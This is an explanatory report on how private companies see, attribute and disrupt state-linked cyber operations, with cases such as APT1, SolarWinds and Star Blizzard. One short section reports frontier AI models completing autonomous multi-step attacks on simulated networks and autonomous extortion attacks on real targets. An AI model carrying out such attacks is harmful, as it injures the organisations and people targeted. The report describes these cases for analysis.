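# Private technology companies in cyber conflict between states and in the rivalry over AI

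## Why private companies are at the centre of state cyber operations

A cyber operation uses computer networks to steal from, damage or manipulate an opponent. States run such operations against each other constantly, mostly in secret and mostly short of war. Their aims are old. *The Cyber Dimensions of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Grossman, Kaminska and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of officials, academics and threat analysts, lists sabotage, influence and espionage.

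Espionage is the theft of information. In autumn 2026, hackers linked to China tried to steal the passwords of American experts on AI policy to learn about US strategy and regulation, according to *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026). Sabotage puts systems out of action. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack disabled satellite modems across the country and, as a side effect, shut down wind turbines in Germany. Influence operations try to sway opinion, often through fake accounts and news sites. In April 2026, the Council of the EU sanctioned two entities tied to Russian influence operations, according to CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU institutions.

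The hackers who carry out state cyber operations may be soldiers, intelligence officers or contractors, and outsiders often cannot tell which. The term *state-linked group* covers all of them. It means a hacking group that works for a government or that analysts judge to act in its interest. *Attribution* is a judgement, stated with a degree of confidence, about who carried out an operation.

States account for a small share of cyberattacks. Among attacks with a known motive, extortion and ransomware made up at least 52% and pure espionage only 4%, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). Companies built their defences mainly to protect paying customers from crime, and foreign intelligence services face the same defences.

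States can hardly avoid private companies when they conduct cyber operations. A foreign ministry's staff write in commercial software, send mail through commercial servers and keep files in commercial data centres, so a spy who wants the ministry's documents has to go through those systems. *The rise of companies in the cyber era*, a 2023 journal article, compares this with air defence. Private firms may build a combat aircraft, but only states buy it and an air force flies it. A company that builds network technology usually still owns and runs it, and sells the same product to ministries, banks and schoolchildren.

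### Four sources of company power

The first source of companies' power is their ownership of networks and software, which lets them repair a product, redesign it or refuse to supply it. *The rise of companies in the cyber era* says that companies in cloud computing, search and social media have "almost complete freedom to operate as they see fit", and that most countries have no agency in charge of cloud computing. It makes exceptions for China, Russia and North Korea. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation to assist state intelligence work, and in 2009 the Russian search company Yandex gave a state-owned bank a special share that let the bank veto large sales of Yandex stock. This power therefore belongs mostly to Western companies, especially American ones.

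Companies that own and run software, devices and networks receive *telemetry*, the records these systems send back. Microsoft (2026), in its annual *Digital Defense Report*, counts more than 165 trillion security signals and 5.2 billion screened emails a day. The spread of these records across countries probably matters more than their number. In October 2024 a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, and others call APT29, sent malicious emails to thousands of people in more than 100 organisations. The American and British governments attribute the group to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. A ministry that received one of these emails saw only that email, while Microsoft could see that it belonged to a wider campaign. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard conducts large scale spear phishing campaign using RDP files* (2024) describes targets in dozens of countries and web addresses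 that imitated government bodies and Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft began warning affected customers and published *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as sender domains, file names and server addresses that let others find the same intruder.

No company sees everything, though. According to a post by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, Google reported one of this Russian group's later campaigns, against academics and critics of Russia, and Amazon uncovered another that worked through compromised websites. Telemetry also depends on where a company has customers. Participants at Grossman and colleagues' workshop pointed out that Western firms lost sources of data in Russia when they pulled out in 2022.

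Records are of little use without experts to interpret them, and such experts are scarce. Microsoft says it has the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers. Much of the cyber aid to Ukraine needed expertise that only a few companies had, and within them a fairly small number of people, according to *Building the digital front line* (Schroeder, 2025), an Atlantic Council study based on interviews and roundtables with company and government representatives. Companies had to worry that these people would burn out or be reluctant to work with a government or, especially, a military. Some of the expertise came from public service. CJ Moses, Amazon's security chief, for example, used to lead the technical analysis of intrusions at the FBI's Cyber Division.

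The last source is companies' freedom to act. A company's contracts and terms of service usually let it scan users' mail, block links and close accounts that break the rules. A police force would generally need a warrant or a statute to delete a message from a private mailbox, and another state's help as well if the mailbox were abroad. Companies can also act with very little formality. SpaceX was waiting for Ukraine's final approval of its Starlink satellite internet service when the invasion began. A Ukrainian minister then appealed to Elon Musk on Twitter, and the company switched the service on. "That was our permission", SpaceX's president later said, as quoted by Schroeder.

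A company's contracts give it power only over its own systems, so Microsoft cannot by itself seize a web address that someone else has registered with another firm. *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company obtained a US court order to seize and redirect domains behind three phishing platforms, which Chinese criminals had used to send its customers more than 750 million messages since January. This was a *takedown*, an action that deprives an attacker of servers, domains or accounts. Not all takedowns require a court order, because an administrator with the right access can carry out some of them directly.

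### One email to a defence ministry

Phishing is the use of a deceptive message to get a password or access to a computer. Microsoft alone detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026. That January, APT28 sent a handful of phishing emails. Ukraine's government emergency team, CERT-UA, and the security company Trellix both attribute the group to Russian military intelligence. Trellix's *APT28’s Stealthy Multi-Stage Campaign Leveraging CVE‑2026‑21509 and Cloud C2 Infrastructure* (2026) traces the campaign.

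Over three days the group sent at least 29 different emails to organisations in nine countries, most often defence ministries. Many looked like alerts from a border police force about smuggled weapons. They came from real government mailboxes that the group had hijacked in Romania, Bolivia, Ukraine and elsewhere. Opening the attached document was enough to start the infection, because it exploited a flaw in Microsoft Office. The computer then downloaded malicious software from the web. Some victims' machines began exchanging encrypted files with accounts at Filen, an ordinary commercial storage service, which the hackers used to send instructions and collect stolen data. On others, a hidden add-on copied the victim's mail to two outside mailboxes.

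At nearly every step a different company was in a position to notice something, or to stop it.

| Step | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked government mailbox sends the email | Whoever hosts that mailbox | The host, by locking the account |
| The email reaches the ministry | The ministry's mail provider and any filtering company it pays | Either of them, by holding the email back or removing it after delivery |
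| An official opens the attachment | The maker of the security software on the computer | Microsoft, by correcting the flaw in Office, if the ministry has installed the correction |
| The computer fetches malicious software | The companies that host the web servers | The same companies, or the registrar that sold the web address |
| The computer exchanges files with the hackers | Filen, which can see the accounts but not what the encrypted files contain | Filen, by closing the accounts |
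| An add-on copies mail to the hackers | Microsoft and Proton, which run the two receiving mailboxes | The same two companies, by closing them |

The ministry appears in the table mainly as a customer. It chooses its suppliers and installs their updates, but controls little else. The speed of attacks makes this worse. APT28 was using the Office flaw within 24 hours of Microsoft making it public. Whenever a company announces a repair to its software, it also shows attackers where to look.

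A company that can see a step in an attack may not recognise it, because an email from a genuine government account looks genuine and traffic to a storage service looks like somebody saving files. Trellix says that its email filter caught the attachment by its behaviour, which may well be true, but Trellix has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the filter. The overall picture combined partial findings from several organisations. CERT-UA and the security firm Zscaler reported victims in Ukraine, Slovakia and Romania, and Trellix then added Poland, Slovenia, Turkey, Greece and the United Arab Emirates, according to The Record's *Russian hackers attacking European maritime and transport orgs using Microsoft Office exploit*.

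Governments also do some of this work. CERT-UA was among the first to report the January emails. Moses acknowledges in *Amazon identified internet domains abused by APT29* that CERT-UA also did the initial work in October 2024, when Amazon started to seize the domains that imitated its cloud service. A ministry can also run its own mail server, which removes the provider from the second row of the table, but then no outside provider can pull a malicious message back from every inbox at once. In July 2026 the American cyber defence agency CISA reported a Russia-linked campaign against organisations that use Zimbra, a mail system that customers can host themselves. CERT-EU noted that merely viewing a message could expose up to 90 days of mail.

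### From Google in 2010 to Ukraine in 2022

For years, companies hacked by state-linked groups usually said nothing publicly. Google broke with this practice on 12 January 2010. Its post *A new approach to China* (2010) disclosed an attack "originating from China" that had stolen Google's intellectual property and targeted at least twenty other large firms. Google said that a primary goal was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, but that the intruders got into only two accounts and saw no message contents. It also announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, even if that meant closing the service. Google did not accuse the Chinese government of the attack, and a day later Villeneuve (2010) wrote in *Google's New Approach* that the government's role was unclear. Even so, a company had published the findings of a counter-espionage investigation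 and changed its policy towards a major power because of them.

Over the following decade, this kind of investigation became a business known as commercial threat intelligence, in which firms track state-linked groups and sell what they learn. Mandiant, known for its public reports on such groups, and its competitor CrowdStrike followed operations in Ukraine from at least 2014.

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western companies defended Ukrainian networks and helped the government with *cloud migration*, which means moving data and services from an organisation's own servers to a provider's data centres. In the early months they did so largely without payment or a request from an allied state, and Schroeder concludes that nobody, including the companies, had prepared for the role. Several participants in the workshop of Grossman and colleagues said that governments had been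 supporting industry in Ukraine, rather than the reverse. One pointed to the sums involved. In November 2022 Britain announced a cyber aid package of £6.35 million, while Microsoft valued its own support since February at more than $400 million. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers a single programme and the second is a company's valuation of everything it had committed, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

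### AI developers

An *AI developer*, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, is a company that trains and sells access to *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. AI developers became involved in cyber conflict because hackers started using their products. Microsoft (2026), in a short guide to its annual report, dates the change to autumn 2025, when Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had helped to orchestrate. By the following spring, two frontier models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, had each completed a 32-step attack without human help on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. Autonomous attacks on real targets followed in July 2026, including an automated extortion attack. Such attacks are still rare, and people still direct most complex intrusions.

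A hacker who uses an AI model normally does so on the developer's servers and under its terms of service. The developer can examine the requests, compare them with others from around the world and close the account. It also employs many of the people who best understand what the model can do. But anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it without the developer's servers, so the developer cannot see the requests or cut off the user. Microsoft estimates that open-weight models are about seven months behind closed ones at orchestrating attacks.

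AI developers also differ from mail providers in making a product that states compete over. The hackers who targeted American AI policy experts in 2026 wanted to know what Washington would do about AI.

### What "quasi-sovereign" means

Large technology companies are sometimes compared to states, and there are whole theories of company sovereignty. A narrower test applies to particular decisions. A company is *quasi-sovereign* when it makes a decision that is normally reserved to states, that affects a foreign government, and that no state ordered or can readily reverse.

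The first condition concerns the kind of decision a company makes, so a company does not meet it just by being rich or large. A price rise is a business decision even if many ministries pay it, whereas states normally decide for themselves whether their armies keep their communications in wartime. The second condition excludes decisions that affect only private customers or the company's own government.

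The third condition is the hardest to apply. A company that carries out a government's instruction is acting as that government's agent, however dramatic the result. How easily a state can reverse a company's decision is a matter of degree, because almost every company answers to a legislature that could pass a law to overturn it within a year or two. "Readily" has to mean soon enough to matter, so a court order that restores a satellite link after the battle does not count. The condition refers to any state, including the company's own. If the Ukrainian government cannot undo a decision but the US government can do so with a telephone call, the company is powerful but not quasi-sovereign.

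## How companies attribute cyber operations to states

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes between the machine behind an attack, the person who operated it and the adversary ultimately responsible. Companies usually have good evidence about the machine, but they have to infer the rest, sometimes over several years. For example, nothing about the hijacked mailboxes that APT28 used in January 2026 indicated a link to Russia.

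### Collecting and grouping the traces

Companies find traces of cyber operations in their own telemetry and in the servers and logs of hacked organisations that hire them to investigate. Mandiant specialised in these investigations, and had worked on breaches at hundreds of organisations by the time it published *APT1* (2013), its report on a Chinese espionage group. AI developers now make similar attributions from the requests that users send to their models.

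The records are nearly always incomplete. Logs expire, so the earliest trace may date from long after the break-in. Intruders also rarely connect to a victim directly. They go through *hop points*, usually servers hijacked from a third party, so the address in the victim's logs may belong to a harmless business in another country. And a company sees only some of the victims. Mandiant counted more victims of APT1 each year, but cautioned that the rise might only reflect Mandiant's own growth.

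Analysts then look for intrusions that resemble each other. Palo Alto Networks, an American security company, has published the method used by its research arm, Unit 42. The researchers compare techniques, malicious software, servers, victims and timing, and how carefully the intruders hid their activity. They score each piece of evidence for reliability and credibility, and group similar intrusions into an "activity cluster". In Palo Alto's example, intruders break into several medical organisations through the same flaws, use the same servers and steal data in the same way, but their motive is unknown. The researchers might label this cluster CL-UNK-0042. Once they are confident that a single actor is responsible, they promote the cluster to a temporary group, and may later give it a formal name.

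Shared tools can lead analysts to merge two unrelated groups. APT1 stole passwords mostly with programs that anyone could download, and other groups used some of the same custom malware. Two programs for stealing email were much better evidence of APT1's involvement, because Mandiant had never seen anyone else use them. Shared servers can also mislead analysts, since one hosting firm may rent machines to several groups, and two groups may hijack the same website.

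### Naming the group

Each company has its own scheme for naming hacking groups. According to Forrester's *Decoding The Naming Game*, CrowdStrike uses animals (as in Putter Panda), Mandiant used letters and numbers, and Microsoft uses weather. In Microsoft's scheme, "Typhoon" means that the company attributes a group to China, so using the name amounts to an accusation. Microsoft therefore gives a new group a temporary label until it has high confidence about the group's origin or identity.

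The Council on Foreign Relations' page *PLA Unit 61398* lists six other names for APT1, including Comment Crew, GIF89a and Byzantine Candor. A table matching the names would only partly clear up the confusion, because companies define groups using different data, and one company may treat as two groups what another treats as one.

In June 2025, CrowdStrike and Microsoft announced a table matching their names for the same hacking groups (CrowdStrike, 2025). Microsoft said that Google and Palo Alto Networks would contribute, and that the aim was not a single naming standard. Within Google, the Threat Analysis Group and Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022, also tracked hackers under separate naming schemes. Google began replacing both with a single scheme in July 2026 (*Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*). Forrester is probably right to doubt that standard names alone will make anyone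 safer, but they do make it easier to notice when two companies disagree.

### From a group to a government

Companies usually link an operation to a country through small clues, such as the intruders' working hours, keyboard language, choice of victims and mistakes. Hackers can fake many of these. In February 2018 malicious software disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of the file matched malware from a North Korean group, and researchers at different companies suspected North Korea, China or Russia. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then showed that the matching part did not fit the rest of the program, so somebody had probably planted it. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

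Companies can also mislead each other. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* warns that analysts without a structured method may rely on assumptions, selective evidence or whatever name a competitor already uses. Several companies may then appear to confirm a finding that only one of them investigated.

Knowing which country an operation came from does not establish its government's role. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) reproduces a ten-step scale of state responsibility by the researcher Jason Healey. The scale runs from operations carried out by a government's own cyber forces to operations by private hackers that the government would help to stop. In between, governments suggest targets, offer some support or ignore the activity. Investigators can learn little from technical traces about which of these applies.

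Companies then state their confidence in phrases such as "likely" or "high confidence". They have no common scale, so the same phrase may mean different things at different firms. *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Attacks* (Romanosky, 2017) describes proposals for an international consortium that could, among other things, standardize these statements. No such body has become the accepted authority.

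Finally, the company decides whether to publish its findings. A report helps other organisations defend themselves and brings the company customers, but it also shows the hackers how the company identified them.

### The case against Unit 61398

In 2010 Mandiant wrote that it could not determine how far the Chinese government was involved in the intrusions the company had investigated. Three years later it accused Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, of stealing hundreds of terabytes of data from at least 141 organisations.

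Mandiant had strong evidence of the group's location. Over two years it recorded the group logging in to its hop points 1,905 times. The keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, in 1,849 of these sessions. Of the 832 internet addresses behind the logins, 817 were Chinese, and most belonged to four large networks in Shanghai. The intruders also used hop points to relay traffic between victims' computers and their own, which required them to type in the address of the receiving machine. Of the 614 different addresses they entered, 613 were in the same Shanghai networks. These addresses are harder to fake than a keyboard setting because the relay works only if someone controls the receiving machine.

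Mandiant then compared the group with what it could learn about Unit 61398. The unit had a twelve-storey building in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, and recruited people with computing skills and good English. All but two of the group's 141 victims worked largely in English. An internal memo that Mandiant found online showed the state-owned company China Telecom agreeing to provide fibre-optic connections for the unit because national defence was important. The memo also identified the unit as part of the General Staff's Third Department, which handled signals intelligence.

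Some of the hackers were careless. One, who called himself UglyGorilla, had asked on a Chinese military web forum in 2004 whether China had "cyber troops". He registered the group's first known domain with the email address from his forum profile, and he signed his malware. Elsewhere he gave his name as Wang Dong. China's blocking of Facebook and Twitter also helped the investigators, because it led some hackers to log in to their personal accounts through the foreign servers they used for attacks.

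The weak point in Mandiant's attribution is the step from Shanghai to Unit 61398's building. Millions of people live in Pudong, and Mandiant placed two of the networks there because of a contact address in the telecom company's registration data. It linked the activity to the unit by elimination, writing that the only alternative was a secret, well-funded organisation of mainland Chinese speakers doing the same work "right outside of Unit 61398's gates". The argument is good but circumstantial.

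China called Mandiant's report groundless, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?*. In May 2014 a US grand jury indicted five officers of the unit, including Wang Dong, who used the alias UglyGorilla. The indictment supported Mandiant's finding, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber issues in protest. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain.

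It is hard to say how much of this Mandiant caused. American officials were already pressing Beijing, and they threatened sanctions in the weeks before the agreement. Mandiant hoped only to make the unit's work harder for a time, and exposure seems to achieve roughly that. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University project that examined disclosures about nine hacking groups. It found that the disclosures did not deter similar operations, but that the groups paused their activity.

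### How FireEye found the SolarWinds intrusion

FireEye, another American security company, bought Mandiant at the end of 2013. In late 2020, FireEye's security staff noticed that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account without the employee's knowledge. On 8 December the company announced that hackers had stolen the programs it used to test its clients' defences.

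FireEye's investigators traced the intrusion to a server running Orion, a network management program made by the Texan company SolarWinds. They took the program apart and found a backdoor in an update that carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature. The hackers had broken into SolarWinds, which then unknowingly distributed their code to its customers. FireEye published its findings on 13 December. Up to 18,000 organisations had installed the infected updates, although the hackers exploited far fewer, including nine US federal agencies. Those agencies learned of the espionage operation largely because FireEye had investigated the breach of its own network.

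FireEye found the operation within weeks but did not name a country. It could not match the hackers to any group it knew, so it gave them a provisional label, UNC2452. American agencies said in January 2021 that the operation was probably Russian, and in April the White House attributed it to the SVR. The company, by then called Mandiant again, merged UNC2452 into APT29 in April 2022, sixteen months after it had found the operation.

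### What governments gain and lose

In other cases companies have been quicker than governments. In June 2016 CrowdStrike accused Russia of hacking the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party. The US government first officially blamed Russia in October. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2019) finds that private attributions tend to be faster and more detailed than official ones. They also cover cases where a government would rather stay silent, perhaps because it does the same thing itself. After Chinese hackers stole American personnel records, the US intelligence director James Clapper said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same.

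Intelligence agencies value company attributions mainly because they help keep sources secret. If a government makes an accusation itself, people will ask how it knows, and an honest answer might expose an informant or a foreign network it has hacked. A company can publish its own evidence without revealing those sources. Romanosky adds that governments can raise a company's findings in talks without appearing aggressive themselves. According to *Risky Business*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, US defence secretary Ash Carter praised the practice in 2015 and said that his department took notice when companies exposed hackers.

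When companies publicly attribute cyber operations, governments lose control over the timing. A company may publish in the middle of delicate negotiations, and an early accusation can push a government into reacting before it is ready. Egloff and Smeets also point out that an agency may be quietly collecting intelligence on a group when someone else exposes it, causing the group to change its tools or go silent. They add that a prepared agency can sometimes gain from the disruption by watching the hackers clean up.

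Governments also lose control of the public debate over who was responsible. According to another article for the Council on Foreign Relations, when North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, credible companies offered explanations that competed with the official one, and the uncertainty lasted for weeks. Eichensehr warns of a "cyber-CSI effect", in which detailed company reports lead the public to expect evidence that governments do not want to release.

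Company and government attributions are less separate than they look. Eichensehr notes that at least six companies have alerted the US government before publishing, and cites a report that the government gave Mandiant information for *APT1*. Mandiant wrote that it had relied exclusively on its own unclassified observations. These two accounts of *APT1* are hard to reconcile, and a foreign government would have reason to wonder whether the accusation came from the company or from the US government.

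When a company publicly accuses a state of a cyber operation, the accusation has real diplomatic effects, and no government can take the evidence back once it is public. Making the accusation is still not a quasi-sovereign decision, because newspapers and others outside government regularly accuse states too. Sanctions, indictments and countermeasures remain with governments, and companies mainly influence when governments have to consider them and on what evidence.

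### Which attacks companies report

A single report can be accurate while the published record as a whole is misleading. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) tested this with 700 public reports on targeted attacks between 2009 and 2018, 629 by companies and 71 by independent research centres. They expected companies to neglect civil society, such as activists, journalists and charities, because these groups rarely buy expensive security services and public reports are largely advertising.

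Of the 629 company reports, 82 (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. Only eight tracked commercial spyware used against particular targets, although the number of countries with detected spyware infrastructure grew from 12 in 2012 to 51 in 2018. When companies attributed attacks on civil society to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres attributed six such operations to these three countries and eleven to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

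The 13% does not prove much by itself, since nobody knows the true share of attacks that hit civil society. The independent reports cannot show it either, because many come from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that Deibert directs and that looks specifically for these attacks. The comparison for APT28 is more convincing. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one APT28 phishing campaign, and the security company SecureWorks counted 36% in another. Yet only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two treated it as a priority. The authors accept that these counts cannot establish why companies leave such attacks out, but their commercial explanation fits the pattern well.

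This matters because governments and scholars often have no public source other than company reports. An official who relied on them would know much more about Chinese and Russian spying on ministries than about governments that hack their own critics.

### Whether companies name their own governments

Romanosky and Boudreaux (2021) observe in *Private-Sector Attribution of Cyber Incidents* that threat intelligence companies based in the United States avoid openly attributing operations to the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker listed 22 operations that the United States had sponsored at least partly. American companies do sometimes study such operations. Symantec published some of the most detailed work on Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, but did not say who made it.

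Companies in rival states fill part of this gap. In 2015 Kaspersky described the "Equation Group", exceptionally skilled hackers who could hide malware in the internal software of hard drives. It linked the group to Stuxnet but did not attribute the group's work to the US National Security Agency (NSA), although most observers did. Kaspersky also tracked a group linked to French foreign intelligence, as did Canada's signals intelligence agency, according to Egloff and Smeets. Kaspersky's analysis of the Olympic malware helped to clear North Korea of an attack that turned out to be Russian.

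In 2023 Kaspersky reported finding spyware on its own employees' iPhones and again named no government. Russia's security service, the FSB, accused the NSA the same day and said Apple had helped, which Apple denied.

Security companies collect telemetry from their customers' computers, which makes rival governments wary of them. The Russian company Kaspersky confirmed in 2017 that its antivirus program had copied secret American hacking tools from a computer in the United States. It said it had deleted the tools without sharing them. The US government had by then ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, and in 2024 it banned their sale in the United States.

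Chinese companies name American agencies directly. In 2020 the security company Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets for eleven years. In 2022 Qihoo 360 and a state body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. Their reasoning resembled Mandiant's. They said the hackers worked American office hours, took American holidays off and used American keyboards. Earlier that year, another Chinese company, Pangu Lab, had linked a hidden program to the Equation Group.

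These claims may well be true, since the NSA's job is to spy on foreign governments and militaries. But they relied heavily on American tools and documents that had leaked years before. A match with a leaked tool is weak evidence of who carried out an operation after the leak, because anyone could have obtained the tool. The Northwestern accusation also gave outsiders less to check than *APT1*, which came with more than 3,000 indicators of compromise. It is also difficult to treat the company as independent when a state body signs the report.

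Pressure from abroad, as well as loyalty at home, may influence how Western companies attribute attacks. In February 2026 Palo Alto Networks described a group that broke into government and critical infrastructure organisations in 37 countries, and called it "state-aligned" and based in Asia. Two people quoted in a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2026) said a draft had tied the group to Beijing. They said executives ordered the change because they feared retaliation against staff or clients, after China banned the software of about 15 American and Israeli security companies, including Palo Alto's. The company called any suggestion of a link to the ban "speculative and false". The published version still mentioned a time zone that includes China, and activity against Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama.

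A commentary in The Strategist, *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, argued that the technology industry should consider the national interest as well as its financial interest. This is harder for a firm with employees in China. Palo Alto has five offices there, and the scholar Thomas Rid told Reuters that companies have to consider whether they are putting local staff at risk. Customers could still use the technical findings to protect themselves without knowing who the hackers were. In May 2026, hackers exploited a flaw in Palo Alto's own firewalls. The company again named no country, although the evidence seemed to point to China, according to SecurityWeek's *Palo Alto Zero-Day Exploited in Campaign Bearing Hallmarks of Chinese State Hacking*.

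## How companies disrupt state hackers' infrastructure

Publishing an attribution does not stop the hackers' servers, so interrupting the operation requires a takedown. Companies can close accounts on their own services, get other firms to switch off servers, or ask a court for control of a domain. None of these methods involves breaking into the hackers' own computers, which US law forbids private companies to do. In August 2026 President Trump ordered a programme that would let selected companies break in on the government's behalf.

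### Closing accounts

Companies can act most easily against accounts on their own services, where state-linked groups often hide their traffic. In February 2026 Google closed the accounts and cloud projects of a suspected Chinese espionage group that it calls UNC2814, which cut the group's malware off from its operators. The group had broken into 53 organisations in 42 countries, mainly telecommunications companies and government bodies. Its malware took instructions from an online Google spreadsheet, so the traffic looked like office work.

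Google expected the group to try to come back but thought it would struggle to regain access on this scale. That is plausible, because hackers need years to get into so many networks. But a group that loses an account can open another the same day, and it learns from the closure that somebody is watching.

### Removing servers and proxy networks

Much of the infrastructure that state hackers use belongs to companies that have never heard of them. An investigator who finds a malicious server can send the evidence to the company hosting it, which decides whether to shut it down. Investigators try to get all of a group's servers removed at once, because hackers who lose one will move to the others.

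Residential proxy networks are harder to remove. They consist of phones, television boxes and other home devices, whose owners often don't know that an app is passing strangers' traffic through their connection. A spy in Moscow who rents access can appear to be connecting from a home in Ohio. In January 2026 Google acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks. In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 hacking groups use IPIDEA's addresses, including some from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Google took legal action against the domains that controlled the devices, shared details of the software with other companies, and set Android's built-in scanner to remove apps that contained it.

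By Google's own estimate, the network lost millions of devices. That figure doesn't show how long any spy went without a proxy, since spies could have switched to other networks that sell the same service.

Both operations followed Google's announcement in August 2025 that it was forming a "disruption unit". CyberScoop reported at the time that legal and commercial obstacles to more aggressive action remained. The unit is supposed to "actively shape the outcome of adversary behaviors", according to *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The 2026 operations were less aggressive than that description suggests, with Google acting on its own services, through legal process and with the help of other firms.

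Cleaning up infected devices usually takes a government, because it means entering machines that belong to other people. Karpf's *Three Hands, One Room* describes a case from March 2026 in which US prosecutors got a court's permission to disrupt several botnets (networks of hijacked devices). The case involved more than three million machines, and German and Canadian police took part.

### Seizing domains from Star Blizzard

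A company needs a court order to take over someone else's domain. *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, 2023) describes how Microsoft's lawyers have won many such cases by applying old legal principles about property and civil wrongs to the internet. Trademark law is especially useful because a fake login page normally carries the real company's logo. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, virtually every such case that Microsoft, Google and Meta have brought since 2010 has included a trademark claim. Microsoft's suit against the North Korean group Thallium, for instance, combined a trademark claim with claims under American laws on hacking and stored communications (Microsoft, 2019).

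Star Blizzard is a Russian phishing group that Britain and its allies attribute to the FSB. It studies its targets, poses as someone they trust and steals their email passwords. The Justice Department listed former American intelligence employees and current and former Defense Department staff among the group's targets. Microsoft's *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats* (2024) counts 82 customers the group had targeted since January 2023, or about one attack a week. The group also targeted more than 30 civil society organisations.

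Some of the evidence came from outside Microsoft. Citizen Lab's *Disrupting COLDRIVER* (2024) describes an investigation of phishing by Star Blizzard, also called COLDRIVER, that the lab published with the digital rights group Access Now in August 2024. Microsoft and a body through which non-profit organisations share information about threats then sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., and Access Now filed a declaration in support. The court kept the case secret until 3 October 2024, when it unsealed an order authorising Microsoft to seize 66 domains. The Justice Department seized another 41 at the same time.

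In suits like this the hackers almost never appear, so the judge hears only one side. The order still works because it binds the companies that run the domain name system. The registry for .com, for example, is an American company that keeps the master record of where every .com address leads. A court can order a registry to change that record so that an address leads to a server Microsoft controls, known as a *sinkhole*. Anyone who then clicks on an old phishing link reaches the sinkhole instead of the fake login page. Malware that contacts the domain for instructions also ends up there, and Microsoft can see from the connections which computers are infected. Microsoft used a sinkhole in April 2022 after it won control of seven domains that APT28 was using against targets in Ukraine and elsewhere. *How to Fight Foreign Hackers With Civil Litigation* (Dwyer, Peretti and Skahill, 2022) notes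 that in the same week the Justice Department announced the takedown of a botnet run by another unit of Russian military intelligence.

Microsoft did not expect to stop Star Blizzard for good. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft lawyer Steven Masada said that rebuilding takes the group time and money, and that the open court case would let Microsoft seize new domains quickly. By January 2025, Microsoft and the Justice Department had seized or taken down more than 180 of the group's websites.

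The group resumed phishing within about six weeks. In mid-November 2024, Microsoft saw it emailing its usual targets while posing as a US government official. The email invited them to a WhatsApp group about support for Ukraine and contained a QR code that deliberately didn't work. Targets who wrote back to complain received a link to a second code, which connected their WhatsApp accounts to the hackers' browser. The group may have resumed sooner, since Microsoft called the effect on its phishing "short-term" and noted that it had moved swiftly to new domains.

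Star Blizzard had never used WhatsApp in this way. Microsoft thought the group had probably changed its method because companies and governments had exposed the old one, so it is hard to tell how much the seizures contributed. The new campaign seemed to stop at the end of November, though CyberScoop noted that Microsoft gave no evidence of why.

Microsoft had gone to court 15 times against APT28 and taken more than 100 of its domains before the seizure of April 2022, but the group was still breaking into defence ministries in January 2026. Domains are cheap, and an American judge has no practical way to make Russia's registry hand over a .ru address. An executive at DomainTools, which tracks domains, called the Star Blizzard operation a huge step but probably only "scratching the surface", according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft, DOJ Dismantle Russian Hacker Group Star Blizzard*.

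Domain seizures probably help the people a group is trying to steal from at the time. Nobody knows how many attacks they prevent, because nobody can observe what the group would otherwise have done, and most of the published evidence comes from the company that carried out the seizure. Microsoft can also use the evidence it collects during seizures to improve its products and warn victims. A judge has to approve a domain seizure first and can reverse it, so it is not a quasi-sovereign decision, even when it takes domains from a foreign intelligence service.

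### The debate over hacking back

Some companies would like to *hack back*, which means breaking into an intruder's systems to recover stolen data, gather evidence or do damage. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, with no exception for victims. In December 2025, companies still had no legal basis for their own offensive operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025).

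Several members of Congress have proposed reviving letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels and keep what they captured. Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill against foreign scam operations in August 2025 (Uren, 2025, *America Wants to Hack the Planet*). Senator Mike Lee introduced another in July 2026, under which hackers would split their profits with the government. Neither bill has become law. Security leaders interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* feared that freelance hackers would harm innocent people and ruin police investigations.

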